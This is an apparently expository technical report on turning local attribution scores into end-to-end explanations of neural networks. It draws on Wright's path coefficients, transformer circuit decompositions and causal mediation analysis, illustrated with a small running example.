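# Composing local attributions into global explanations of deep networks

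## Local scores, end-to-end effects and the network as a graph

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple operations. Attribution is the attempt to determine how much each part of the input, or each internal component, contributed to a particular output. A local attribution scores how much one node of the network contributes to another node that it feeds directly, usually in the next layer. People usually want to know the end-to-end effect, which is the influence of an input or component on the final output through every available route. Local attributions are often quick to compute and easy to understand, so composing them is an appealing way to estimate this effect. They can be multiplied, added or passed along from layer to layer. Whether the result matches the true effect depends on how the layers combine their inputs,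 and the match is exact only in special cases.

An explanation can be "global" in the sense that it spans the depth of the network, which is the sense that matters most here. Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) used the word this way in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, a study of the language model BERT. In 90% of attention heads (components described below), they found a correlation above 0.85 between the head's weights and a gradient-based measure of influence. The agreement broke down when they traced influence back to the original words, because every layer below had mixed the words together. In another common sense, an explanation is global when it covers many inputs. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles* (2021), for instance, combines explanations of single cases into a ranking of variables for a whole dataset. The two senses are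 independent. A trace of one sentence through all the layers of a model is global in depth and local in inputs, and most methods in the following sections produce traces of this kind.

### Paths and path products

A network can be drawn as a directed graph. Each node represents a quantity that the network computes, and an edge runs from one node to another when the first feeds directly into the second. The graph of a feedforward network has no cycles. A path is a chain of edges from an input or internal node to the output.

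The basic recipe for composing local attributions has two steps. Multiply the scores of the edges along each path, which gives the path product. Then add the path products over all the paths:

total = Σ (over paths) Π (over edges on the path) local score

Multiplication makes sense because effects scale. If a one-unit change in A changes B by 2, and a one-unit change in B changes C by 3, then a one-unit change in A changes C by 6 through B. The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out this method for linear systems in the 1920s. Methods for neural networks differ in the scores they put on the edges. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) expresses the derivative of an output as a sum over paths, where each path contributes a product of weights and slopes of nonlinear functions. *Quantifying Attention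 Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses attention weights as the factors and treats each one as the proportion of information that passes along its edge.

If a matrix holds the scores between each pair of neighbouring layers, multiplying the matrices adds up all the paths without listing them. Examining the paths one by one is much harder because there are so many. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, count about 10²⁸ paths in a network that is small by current standards, with 784 inputs and twelve layers of 128 units.

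A much smaller network will serve as the running example. One input x feeds two hidden units, h1 and h2, and both feed the output y:

h1 = 2x

h2 = −x

y = 3·h1 + 4·h2 + k·h1·h2

The input moves from a baseline of 0 to 1, and k is a constant. When k = 0, the path through h1 has edge scores 2 and 3, so its path product is 6. The path through h2 has edge scores −1 and 4, so its path product is −4. The total is 2, which matches the change in y from 0 at the baseline to 2 at x = 1. When k = 1, the same edge scores still give a total of 2, but the output at x = 1 is 0, so the true end-to-end effect is 0. This gap involves interaction between the two hidden units. Later sections explain it and describe how each method handles it.

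Even with k = 0, the two paths in the example partly offset each other, so the total doesn't show how strong each path is. This is called cancellation, and it recurs in real networks. Liu and colleagues describe a toy network that computes a + b − ab. For some inputs, a negative direct path from a to the output exactly offsets a positive path from a through a hidden unit. The total score of a is then zero, although a is active and both paths have nonzero scores. A total near zero can therefore mean either that a component has no effect or that it has opposing effects that cancel.

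### What a transformer layer computes

Most of the methods in later sections apply to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. Each token position then has a residual stream, a running sum of vectors to which each layer adds its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the stream at any depth as the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far.

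A layer usually has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query vector for the position it is updating and a key vector for each position it may draw on. A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one, converts the dot products of the query with the keys into attention weights. The head also multiplies the stream at each position by a value matrix to get a value vector. It averages the value vectors using the attention weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the choice of source positions is separable from what the head copies. The attention weights determine the positions, while the value and output matrices determine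 what is copied from them. An attention weight alone therefore doesn't give the size or direction of the vector it multiplies.

The other block, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. In current models, a normalisation step precedes each block. The standard version subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scaling and shift. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

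Much of this is linear. The nonlinear parts inside a layer are the softmax that produces the attention weights, the function applied to each neuron, and the division by the standard deviation. Attention is further complicated because the head multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the input, much as the running example multiplies h1 by h2.

The additive stream makes some decompositions very simple. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, split the logits into one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding. These terms record direct contributions only. Whatever a head does by changing the input of a later head sits inside the later head's term. To bring out such indirect routes, they strip a two-layer transformer down until each layer is a single matrix, W1 and W2,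 with an unembedding matrix U. Multiplying out the layers gives

output = xU + xW1U + xW2U + xW1W2U

Each path has one term: one path skips both layers, two go through a single layer, and one goes through both. Elhage and colleagues use the term "path expansion" for rewriting a product over layers as a sum over end-to-end paths. The expansion is exact here because nothing nonlinear remains.

Edges in a transformer skip layers because whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays available to all later components, so each head or MLP has an edge to every one after it. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) gives each head separate entry points for its queries, keys and values. A path through the values changes what the head copies, while a path through the queries or keys changes where it copies from. Heads and MLP blocks are the usual nodes, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*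 (2026) notes that researchers also use single neurons, or features extracted from the activations by a separate trained network.

### Sensitivity, effect and share

An end-to-end score can be meant as one of three things. It may be a sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes when an input or component changes by a tiny amount. It may be the effect of a finite change, such as deleting a word or resetting a head to its baseline. Finally, it may be a share of the output or of the output's change from a baseline. Shares must satisfy completeness, which means they add up exactly to the total.

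Ancona and colleagues separate sensitivities from the other two with an investment example. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. This reverses the ranking, though both rankings are correct. (Ancona and colleagues call the sensitivities "local" and the dollar amounts "global", which is yet another use of those words.) *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) draws the same distinction for image classifiers, where a gradient explains a change in the output rather than its value.

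In a linear model, an input's effect equals its share of the output, but the two differ when inputs act jointly. Suppose the output is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1, with baselines of 0. Resetting either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1. Both effects are correct, but they cannot serve as shares because they sum to twice the output. An experimenter can measure the effects but needs a rule to divide the joint effect between the inputs. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) treats estimating a causal effect and dividing a joint effect among its causes as separate tasks, even when both use interventions.

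The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. All inputs start at baseline and are switched to their actual values one at a time, in some order. Each input is credited with the change in output when it switches, and its credits are averaged over every possible order. In the product example, whichever input switches first earns 0 and the other earns 1, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Shapley values always sum to the total change in output, because the credits do so in every order. Computing them takes a lot of work, since n inputs have n! orders, or 2ⁿ combinations of switched and unswitched inputs. The values also depend on how "baseline" is defined for an absent input, meaning one that has not been switched. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that one can replace an absent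 input with a reference value, or average over the values that the data make plausible given the inputs that are present. The two choices generally give different Shapley values unless the inputs are statistically independent.

The running example does not distinguish the targets when k = 0. The slope of y is 2 everywhere, moving x from 0 to 1 raises y by 2, and the two paths' shares are 6 and −4. Ancona and colleagues studied linearity more generally by comparing five methods, including Occlusion, which sets one input at a time to zero, and Integrated Gradients, which averages derivatives along a straight line from the baseline to the input. They proved that the scores in every group of inputs, whatever its size, can add up to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly, because one number per input cannot capture interactions between inputs.

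In nonlinear models, a method can succeed at one task and fail at another. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues removed pixels in the order of their scores. Removing Occlusion's top pixels had the larger impact at first, but after about 20 removals, removing Integrated Gradients' top pixels had more. Occlusion had measured each pixel in isolation, while Integrated Gradients had better captured the combined effect of many pixels. This difference surely explains some of the widespread disagreement among attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

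### Testing a score against the network

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what happens when someone changes the network or its input. The test for a sensitivity is a small change, and a correctly computed derivative will pass it, but the derivative may not accurately predict the effect of a larger change.

Ablation directly tests a finite effect. Abnar and Zuidema replace each word of a sentence in turn with a marker for an unknown word, record how much the probability of the correct answer changes, and check whether attention-based scores rank the words in the same order. Inside the network, an experimenter can set a component's activation to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on another input, and these choices can give different answers. Activation patching uses the last option. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, such as a sentence about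 Paris and the same sentence about Rome, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures the change in output. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) notes that this procedure is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention.

According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying an activation from the intact run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the reverse direction tests whether it is necessary. Redundancy makes the two results differ. If several components each carry enough of the signal, restoring any one of them recovers the answer, but ablating any one of them doesn't change it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified single-block model that, without further assumptions, neither effect bounds the other.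 A composed score may therefore predict patching well and ablation badly. A sum over paths is also more likely to match the network when effects are measured in logits, because most patching effects are roughly additive in logits, while probabilities exaggerate changes near a threshold.

Shares are harder to test. Completeness is a weak check, since a method that assigned the whole change to one arbitrary input would pass it. The usual test for image classifiers uses only the ranking of the pixels. A deletion curve tracks the model's confidence as pixels are replaced with a baseline value, starting with the highest-ranked, and a good ranking makes it fall fast. An insertion curve starts from the baseline image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good ranking makes it rise fast. The area under each curve is the score.

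These curves depend heavily on what replaces the pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that this is true even for a linear model. If pixels are set to zero, the best ranking comes from multiplying each pixel by its gradient, because zeroing a pixel removes its weight times its value, which is its share of the output. If random noise is added to the pixels instead, the best ranking comes from the gradient alone, because noise moves the output in proportion to the weight, which is the output's sensitivity to that pixel. The replacement rule therefore determines whether the curve tests shares or sensitivities. On ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the deletion ranking of more than 15 methods changed with the replacement. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the distribution of natural images.

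Changing the input and watching the output cannot show whether an explanation has found the paths that the original prediction relied on. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, designed a method that optimises the insertion score directly, and it scored higher than any other method they tried. They then disabled enough of the internal channels supporting the original prediction to halve the model's confidence on the intact image, but 79–82% of the insertion score remained. The selected pixels did control the output, but largely through routes that the original prediction had not relied on. Testing a claim about a path therefore requires an intervention on the path itself, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes how to make one. Patching a node changes what all its successors receive, while patching an edge changes only what one successor receives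 from that node.

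## Path coefficients: multiplying along paths in linear systems

Sewall Wright began multiplying coefficients along paths because he could not intervene on the paths that interested him. By 1915 he was working on inheritance at the US Department of Agriculture, and he wanted to know how much each of several causes contributed to an animal's traits. He could not get this from correlations, because a correlation gives only "the resultant of all connecting paths of influence", as he wrote in *Correlation and Causation* (1921). So he drew the causes as a diagram of arrows, gave each arrow an unknown number, and solved for the numbers that would reproduce the observed correlations. He called these numbers path coefficients and described the method more fully in 1934.

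Wright's simplest example concerns the birth weight of guinea pigs, and Geary (1975), in *The Method of Path Coefficients and OLS Regression*, goes through the arithmetic. Guinea pigs from large litters weigh less at birth. Wright assumed that a large litter acts by two routes, slower growth before birth and a shorter gestation, and that growth and gestation together determine weight. He had three correlations: −0.66 between litter size and weight, −0.48 between litter size and gestation, and 0.56 between gestation and weight. Let g be the coefficient from litter size to growth, w the one from growth to weight, and t the one from gestation to weight, with every variable in units of its standard deviation. Then

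−0.66 = g·w − 0.48·t

0.56 = t − 0.48·g·w

The solution is t = 0.32 and g·w = −0.51. The correlation of −0.66 therefore splits into −0.51 through growth and −0.15 through gestation. Wright concluded that litter size has more than three times as much linear effect through growth as through gestation. A third equation, based on the assumption that growth and gestation account for all the variation in weight, gives the separate values g = −0.59 and w = 0.86.

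Wright had no measurements of growth. Geary objects that "growth" here is just whatever variable completes the equation for weight, and Wright himself noted that the −0.51 could stand for every influence of litter size that bypasses gestation. So a path product can be correct for the combined effect of several routes without identifying the mechanism its label suggests.

### Correlations and causal effects

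Wright's tracing rules give the correlation between two variables by multiplying the coefficients along each path that connects them and adding the products. A path may run backwards along arrows and then forwards, but never forwards and then backwards. It may pass through each variable only once and include at most one two-headed arrow, which marks a correlation that the diagram leaves unexplained.

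The rule for causal effects is simpler because it counts only paths that follow every arrow forwards. For example, two paths add up to the observed correlation of 0.56 between gestation and birth weight. The direct arrow contributes 0.32. The other path runs back from gestation to litter size and then forwards through growth to weight, contributing (−0.48) × (−0.59) × 0.86 = 0.24. If a breeder could lengthen gestation by one standard deviation without changing the litter, the model predicts that weight would increase by only 0.32 standard deviations. The other 0.24 arises because small litters have both longer gestations and faster growth.

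Two variables can be correlated even when neither affects the other. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) describes Wright's 1920 study of coat patterns, in which three paths connect a pair of littermates: one through each parent's genes and one through the environment they shared before birth. No arrow runs from one littermate to the other, so the causal effect is zero. Using correlations between relatives, Wright attributed 42.2% of the variation in coat pattern in a randomly mating group to heredity and 57.5% to irregularities in development, which left very little for the shared environment.

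An explanation of a neural network usually concerns what happens when something changes, so it needs the rule for causal effects.

### The matrix form

Let B be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the direct effect of node j on node i. *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models* (Bollen and Pearl, 2012) uses such a matrix, with zeros on the diagonal because no variable directly affects itself. A zero elsewhere is a causal assumption that node j has no direct effect on node i.

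Multiplying B by itself adds up the products over all paths with two edges, because the entry of B² in row i and column j is the sum of B_ik × B_kj over every intermediate node k. In the same way, B³ covers the paths with three edges. The matrix of total effects is therefore

T = B + B² + B³ + …

In a graph without cycles, no path can have more edges than there are nodes to visit, so the powers eventually become zero and the series stops. Multiplying I + B + B² + … by I − B, where I is the identity matrix, cancels every term except I. It follows that

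T = (I − B)⁻¹ − I

The subtracted I stands for the "path" of length zero from each node to itself.

With k = 0, the matrix B for the running example has four nonzero entries: 2 from x to h1, −1 from x to h2, 3 from h1 to y, and 4 from h2 to y. B² has only one nonzero entry, from x to y, which equals 3 × 2 + 4 × (−1) = 2. B³ is zero, so the total effect of x on y is 2, as before. Attribution graphs, a much later method, apply the same series to a linear approximation of a language model.

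### Why the rule is exact

The proof traces the effect of a one-unit increase in a source node s through the network, one node at a time. If the change at every node feeding node i equals the sum of the path products from s to that feeding node, then four assumptions determine the change at i.

The equations are linear, so a change in any node that feeds i changes i by that amount times a coefficient. The causes are additive, so these contributions sum, with no extra term for two causes changing together. The coefficients do not depend on the state of the network, so they are the same for any baseline and any size of change. No paths are missing, so nothing else changes i.

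The change at i is therefore the sum, over all nodes j that feed into i, of B_ij times the sum of the path products from s to j. Every path from s to i has exactly one last edge, so this counts each path exactly once. The argument proceeds forward from s to the output.

Setting k = 1 in the running example breaks additivity. Equivalently, it makes the coefficient of h1 depend on the state, since the direct effect of h1 on y is now 3 + h2. At x = 1, the product h1·h2 is −2, which accounts for the gap between the paths' total and the true effect. Missing a path causes a different error. An analyst who overlooked h2 would wrongly predict a change of 6 even with k = 0.

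When the assumptions hold, each path's product is also exact. If an experimenter keeps h2 at its baseline of 0 while x moves to 1, y rises by 6, the product along the remaining path. Mediation analysis estimates an indirect effect with the same product.

### Standardised coefficients and shares

Wright measured each variable in standard deviations. A path coefficient is therefore the ordinary coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of the cause and divided by that of the effect. *A Causality Perspective of Genomic Breed Composition for Composite Animals* derives this formula from ordinary regression. When path coefficients are multiplied along a path, the standard deviations of the intermediate nodes cancel and only those of the first and last nodes remain, so the multiplication rule still holds for standardised variables.

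If x has a standard deviation of 1 in some dataset and k = 0, then h1 and y each have a standard deviation of 2, and h2 has a standard deviation of 1. The standardised coefficients from x are 1 and −1, and those into y are 3 and 2. The path products are therefore 3 and −2, half their original values, and the total is 1. Doubling both original weights into y raises the true effect of x on y from 2 to 4, but all the standardised coefficients stay the same because the standard deviation of y also doubles. A standardised coefficient measures influence relative to the variation in a particular dataset, so it can hide a change in the mechanism.

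Wright recognised this limitation in *Statistical Methods in Biology* (1931), where he wanted to apply an estimate of how home environment affects IQ scores in adopted children to children living with their biological parents. He warned that only the coefficient in original units transfers directly, because a path coefficient also depends on how the causes vary together in each group. When the statistician John Tukey and others later recommended dropping standardised coefficients, Wright objected in *Path Coefficients and Path Regressions* (1960) to treating the two forms as competing alternatives. Original units are still the natural choice for predicting the effect of an intervention on a network.

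Path coefficients are also easy to confuse with shares. In the running example, they can exceed 1, and the two into y sum to 5. Wright calculated shares of variation separately, by multiplying each path coefficient by the correlation between that cause and the effect. These shares sum to 1 if the causes completely determine the effect. In the birth-weight example, growth's share is 0.82 and gestation's is 0.18, although their path coefficients are 0.86 and 0.32.

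Other formulas divide the variation differently. Litter size and gestation together account for 0.51 of the variance in birth weight. Geary attributes 0.436 to litter size and 0.077 to gestation, because he assigns to the earlier cause everything it can explain alone, including its effect through gestation. Wright's formula, applied to the same data, attributes 0.335 to litter size and 0.177 to gestation. The formulas differ only in how they divide the variation that the two causes share.

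Multiplying shares as if they were effects also gives the wrong answer. If we rescale the coefficients in the running example so that those into each node sum to 1, both edges leaving x become 1, since x is the only cause of h1 and of h2, and the edges into y become 3/7 and 4/7. The path products then add up to 1, as they would for almost any other weights, because x is the only input and receives the whole share. The rescaling therefore loses the size of the effect and the negative sign on the second path.

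### The objections of Niles and Freedman

Henry Niles attacked Wright's method in 1922. Niles was a follower of Karl Pearson, who had developed the mathematics of correlation, and like Pearson he regarded causation as nothing more than perfect correlation. He also objected that a simple diagram could never represent how several variables truly act on one another, because every cause has causes of its own, and tracing them back "would cover the whole universe".

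Niles also produced examples in which the method seemed to yield impossible coefficients. Dong traces these to missing arrowheads in Niles's diagrams. The tracing rules depend on the direction of the arrows, so without arrowheads a reader can't tell a permitted path through a common cause from a forbidden one through a common effect.

Wright replied in 1923 that he had never claimed to deduce causes from correlations, and that his method combined correlations with causal knowledge the researcher already had. Denis and Legerski (2006) recount in *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* that Niles then conceded the mathematics "when the preliminary assumptions regarding the basis of the method are granted", but refused to grant those assumptions. Wright's only answer about where a diagram may stop was that isolating part of the universe worked well enough in practice. According to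 Dong, later work on causal graphs justified leaving out the history of a diagram's starting variables if those variables are statistically independent of one another.

By the 1980s, path analysis was common in the social sciences, where such assumptions are much harder to defend. In *As Others See Us*, the statistician David Freedman (1987) examined a comparison of schooling and social mobility in Scotland and the United States. He began with an invented survey in which each extra year of education is associated with about 5% more income. That figure predicts the effect of sending people back to school only if the data arose as they would have in a controlled experiment. Family background, for example, may raise both education and income. A researcher can add it to the diagram, but age, sex and ability may need to be added for the same reason, and the researcher cannot tell from the data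 in the model when the list is complete.

Freedman named three main threats: measurement error, omitted variables and nonlinearity. His example of nonlinearity is Y = X², with X spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of zero, which suggests that X has no effect, although X determines Y completely. Freedman acknowledged that Wright had stressed the assumptions in 1934, but he complained that later users mostly ignored them.

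The same journal issue carried replies, including Bentler (1987), *Structural Modeling and the Scientific Method*, and Muthén (1987), *Response to Freedman's Critique of Path Analysis*, which called for better methodological training. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2015), in *David Freedman, Statistics, and Structural Equation Models*, thinks the defenders of the time argued badly because they were as confused about the models as their critics. Bollen and Pearl give an answer close to Wright's. Researchers put causal assumptions into a model and work out what follows, and some of those assumptions have consequences that data can contradict. This refutes the charge that path analysis inherently confuses correlation with causation, but it doesn't address Freedman's main complaint, which was that the assumptions of particular studies were implausible.

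Freedman's position shifted somewhat. He came to formulate causal models with "response schedules", which state the value a variable would take for each setting of its causes. Pearl considers these equivalent to the structural equations that Freedman had criticised. But in *From Association to Causation via Regression* (1997), Freedman still judged the use of regression to find causes in social science unsuccessful. His later review, *Linear Statistical Models for Causation*, requires the coefficients and error distributions to remain stable under intervention.

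### What changes in a neural network

Most of these objections are about not knowing the graph or its coefficients, and an analyst with access to a trained network knows both. The code specifies which nodes feed which, and the weights are exact numbers that don't have to be inferred from noisy measurements. The regress that worried Niles stops at the input, because once the input is given, the network's output depends on nothing earlier. Each unit's formula is also literally a response schedule, since the computer applies it to whatever values it receives, including values that an experimenter has patched in. Anyone with access to the network can therefore run the experiment directly instead of relying on Freedman's experiment by nature.

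The old difficulties return if analysts estimate the coefficients from recorded activations instead. In the running example with k = 0, both h1 and y equal 2x, so regressing y on h1 gives a slope of 1, but raising h1 by one unit with h2 held fixed raises y by 3. Adding h2 to the regression doesn't help, because h1 is always −2 times h2 and more data of this kind can't separate their effects. Reading the weights or patching h1 gives the correct coefficient of 3.

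The problem of omitted variables can also return when an analyst replaces the full network with a small graph of selected heads or extracted features. The parts left out then correspond to Freedman's error term. They may change when the analyst changes a selected node, in which case the paths in the small graph will miss part of the effect.

Nonlinearity remains a problem even when the network is fully known. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The sum of two such units, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), equals the absolute value of x. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and −1 for negative ones, so the slope averages zero over a symmetric dataset, much as in Freedman's example. The weights are fixed, but each path's coefficient depends on whether the input to its ReLU is positive.

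### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has many layers but no nonlinear functions, and it meets all four assumptions. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's vector by a weight matrix and may add a constant vector. The constants cancel when one compares two runs, so for L layers

change in output = W_L · … · W_2 · W_1 · change in input

Each entry of the product matrix is the sum of the path products from one input to one output. At any depth, this sum gives the exact effect on the output of changing the input by any amount. If the layers have skip connections, each factor becomes I + W, and multiplying out the product gives the path expansion that Elhage and colleagues use.

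The products along individual paths depend on which quantities the analyst chooses as nodes, but their total does not. In the running example with k = 0, if we replace the hidden units by g1 = h1 + h2 and g2 = h2, then g1 = x and g2 = −x, and the output becomes y = 3·g1 + g2. The path products change from 6 and −4 to 3 and −1, but the total is still 2 and the network computes the same function of x. The amount of cancellation inside a linear network therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of nodes.

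The product of the weight matrices is a single matrix, so one linear layer can compute anything a deep linear network can. Practical networks benefit from depth because they have nonlinear functions between the layers, and those functions make the coefficients depend on the input.

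## Mediation analysis: what the product means when causes interact

A mediator is a variable that carries part of a cause's effect to an outcome, and mediation analysis tries to measure that part. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots). The pill also prevents pregnancy, which makes thrombosis more likely, so the pill has a harmful direct effect and a protective indirect effect. In a linear system, the indirect effect is a path product of the kind Wright used. When causes interact, the product can still be correct for one kind of indirect effect, but the products for different paths no longer add up to the total effect.

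### The product and difference methods

Baron and Kenny made the product method popular in the social sciences with a paper in 1986. Let A be the cause, M the mediator and Y the outcome. Leaving out random errors, the researcher fits two linear equations:

M = β0 + β1·A

Y = θ0 + θ1·A + θ2·M

The indirect effect is then the product β1·θ2, and the direct effect is θ1. The difference method, more common in epidemiology, uses a regression of Y on A alone. The researcher takes the coefficient of A from that regression and subtracts θ1. Substituting the equation for M into the equation for Y shows why the answers agree:

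Y = (θ0 + θ2·β0) + (θ1 + β1·θ2)·A

Without the mediator, the coefficient of A is θ1 + β1·θ2, and subtracting θ1 leaves β1·θ2. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *A Tutorial on Conducting Mediation Analysis with Exposure Mixtures* that the two methods give identical estimates in linear models without interaction, but not in general.

*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) cites a count in which about 60% of recent papers in leading social psychology journals included a mediation test. But *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2020) points out that the traditional approach to mediation analysis defines the indirect effect as the product of two regression coefficients. Checking whether this product is right requires a definition of the indirect effect that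 doesn't depend on the regression.

### Definitions that do not depend on a model

Robins and Greenland supplied such definitions in 1992, and Pearl developed them in 2001. Write M(a) for the value M takes when A is set to a, and Y(a, m) for the outcome when A is set to a and M to m. If A moves from a baseline of 0 to 1, the total effect is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). The indirect effects also use mixed settings, in which M takes the value that belongs to one level of A while A itself is at the other:

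PIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

NIE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the change in the outcome when only the mediator moves to its new value. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change lost when only the mediator returns to baseline. Authors use "natural indirect effect" for both quantities. Pearl keeps the cause at baseline, which gives the PIE, while Wang and colleagues keep it at its new value. Here NIE always has the second meaning.

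Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. If recovery counts as 1 and no recovery as 0, the PIE through aspirin is 0, because aspirin without the treatment achieves nothing. The NIE is 1, because withholding aspirin from the treated patient removes the whole benefit. Both values are correct because they measure different effects.

In a network, patching a component's value from the new run into the baseline run gives the pure indirect effect (PIE). Patching its baseline value into the new run gives the natural indirect effect (NIE), measured as the fall in the output.

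Each indirect effect adds to a particular direct effect to give the total effect. The NIE is added to Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)), the effect of changing A while M stays at its baseline value. The PIE is added to Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)), the effect of changing A while M is held at its new value. Mixing the pairs generally gives the wrong total.

### Adding an interaction

The simplest interaction adds a product term to the outcome equation:

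Y = θ0 + θ1·A + θ2·M + θ3·A·M

The mediator moves from β0 to β0 + β1. When A stays at 0, the new term is zero and each unit of M adds θ2 to the outcome. When A is 1, each unit adds θ2 + θ3. Therefore

PIE = β1·θ2

NIE = β1·(θ2 + θ3)

*Optimal Tests of the Composite Null Hypothesis Arising in Mediation Analysis* (Miles and Chambaz, 2021) gives the same formula for the NIE between any two levels of the cause, except that θ3 is multiplied by the new level and the whole expression by the difference between the levels. The gap between the NIE and the PIE is β1·θ3, called the mediated interaction. In the aspirin example, β1 and θ3 are 1 and the other coefficients are 0, so the product β1·θ2 is 0 even though the treatment cures the patient.

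The product method therefore still gives the PIE when there is an interaction, as Lok and Bosch (2020) point out in *Causal organic indirect and direct effects*. The difference method, however, subtracts θ1 from the total effect, which is now θ1 + θ3·β0 + β1·(θ2 + θ3), and this leaves the NIE plus θ3·β0. The extra term depends on the mediator's baseline level, not on any change in the mediator. It also depends on the units, since measuring a temperature in kelvins instead of degrees Celsius would change β0 and therefore the supposed indirect effect.

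The running example with k = 1 has the same form. Take h1 as the mediator. Since h2 = −x, the output is

y = −4x + 3·h1 − x·h1

so θ1 = −4, θ2 = 3 and θ3 = −1, while β0 = 0 and β1 = 2. The PIE through h1 is 2 × 3 = 6, and the NIE is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. The mediated interaction is −2, and the other route, through h2, contributes −4 when h1 stays at baseline. Together 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, the true total effect.

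Patching confirms these values. Setting h1 to 2 in the baseline run raises y from 0 to 6. Resetting h1 to 0 in the run with x = 1 lowers y from 0 to −4.

With h2 as the mediator, the PIE is −4 and the NIE is −6. The two PIEs add up to 2, which leaves out the interaction, and the two NIEs add up to −2, which counts it twice. The path products of 6 and −4 from the start of the report are pure indirect effects. Each correctly predicts the effect of moving one hidden unit alone, but their sum is wrong because the units move together.

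### Curved outcomes and the products that survive

Nonlinearity can make the product wrong even when the cause acts only through the mediator. Suppose M = 2A and Y = ReLU(M − 1). As A moves from 0 to 1, M moves from 0 to 2 and Y from 0 to 1. The slope of Y with respect to M is 0 at the start and 1 at the end. Multiplying these slopes by β1 = 2 gives estimates of 0 and 2 for the indirect effect, but the true effect is 1.

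A nonlinear function of a sum can create an interaction even if the equation has no A·M term. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the first answer has a logit of 0 at baseline. The cause adds 2 to the logit directly and 2 through the mediator. In logits, the PIE and the NIE are both 2. In probabilities, moving only the mediator raises the first answer from 0.50 to 0.88, a PIE of 0.38. When the direct contribution is already present, the mediator raises it from 0.88 to 0.98, an NIE of 0.10. Whether two causes interact can therefore depend on the scale of the outcome. Shpitser notes that the product and difference methods stop agreeing for binary outcomes, which researchers usually model with this kind of nonlinear function.

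Lok and Bosch found a product rule that holds for any type of outcome, provided that the mediator has only two values:

PIE = (change in the probability that M = 1) × (effect of moving M from 0 to 1 while A = 0)

Curvature doesn't matter here because a straight line passes through any two points. For a binary outcome, the rule gives a difference in probabilities. If background variables affect both M and Y, the researcher applies the rule separately to each group of people with the same values of those variables, then averages the products. Replacing A = 0 with A = 1 gives the corresponding rule for the NIE.

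The order of averaging and multiplying matters even in linear models. Nguyen and colleagues list the conditions under which the product of coefficients equals a causal indirect effect. One is that either the effect of A on M or the effect of M on Y is the same in every case, or the two effects vary independently. Suppose A raises M by 2 in half of all cases, but M has no effect on Y in those cases. In the other half, A has no effect on M, but each unit of M raises Y by 2. Both average effects are 1, so their product is 1, but the indirect effect is 0 in every case.

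### What rerunning the system makes easy

An effect can be well defined but impossible to learn from the available data. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and much of the mediation literature is about it.

To find a patient's PIE, for example, a researcher must know how much aspirin the patient would take under treatment and then observe the outcome of that dose without treatment. Pearl notes that this comparison would require testing the same people twice, which is rarely feasible. When each group contains different people, researchers usually assume that, among people with the same background variables, the mediator's value at one level of the cause is independent of the outcomes at the other. No data can test this "cross-world" assumption, because no one can be observed at both levels of the cause at once. In a later paper, Pearl blamed the difficulty for nine years of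 neglect after Robins and Greenland's work.

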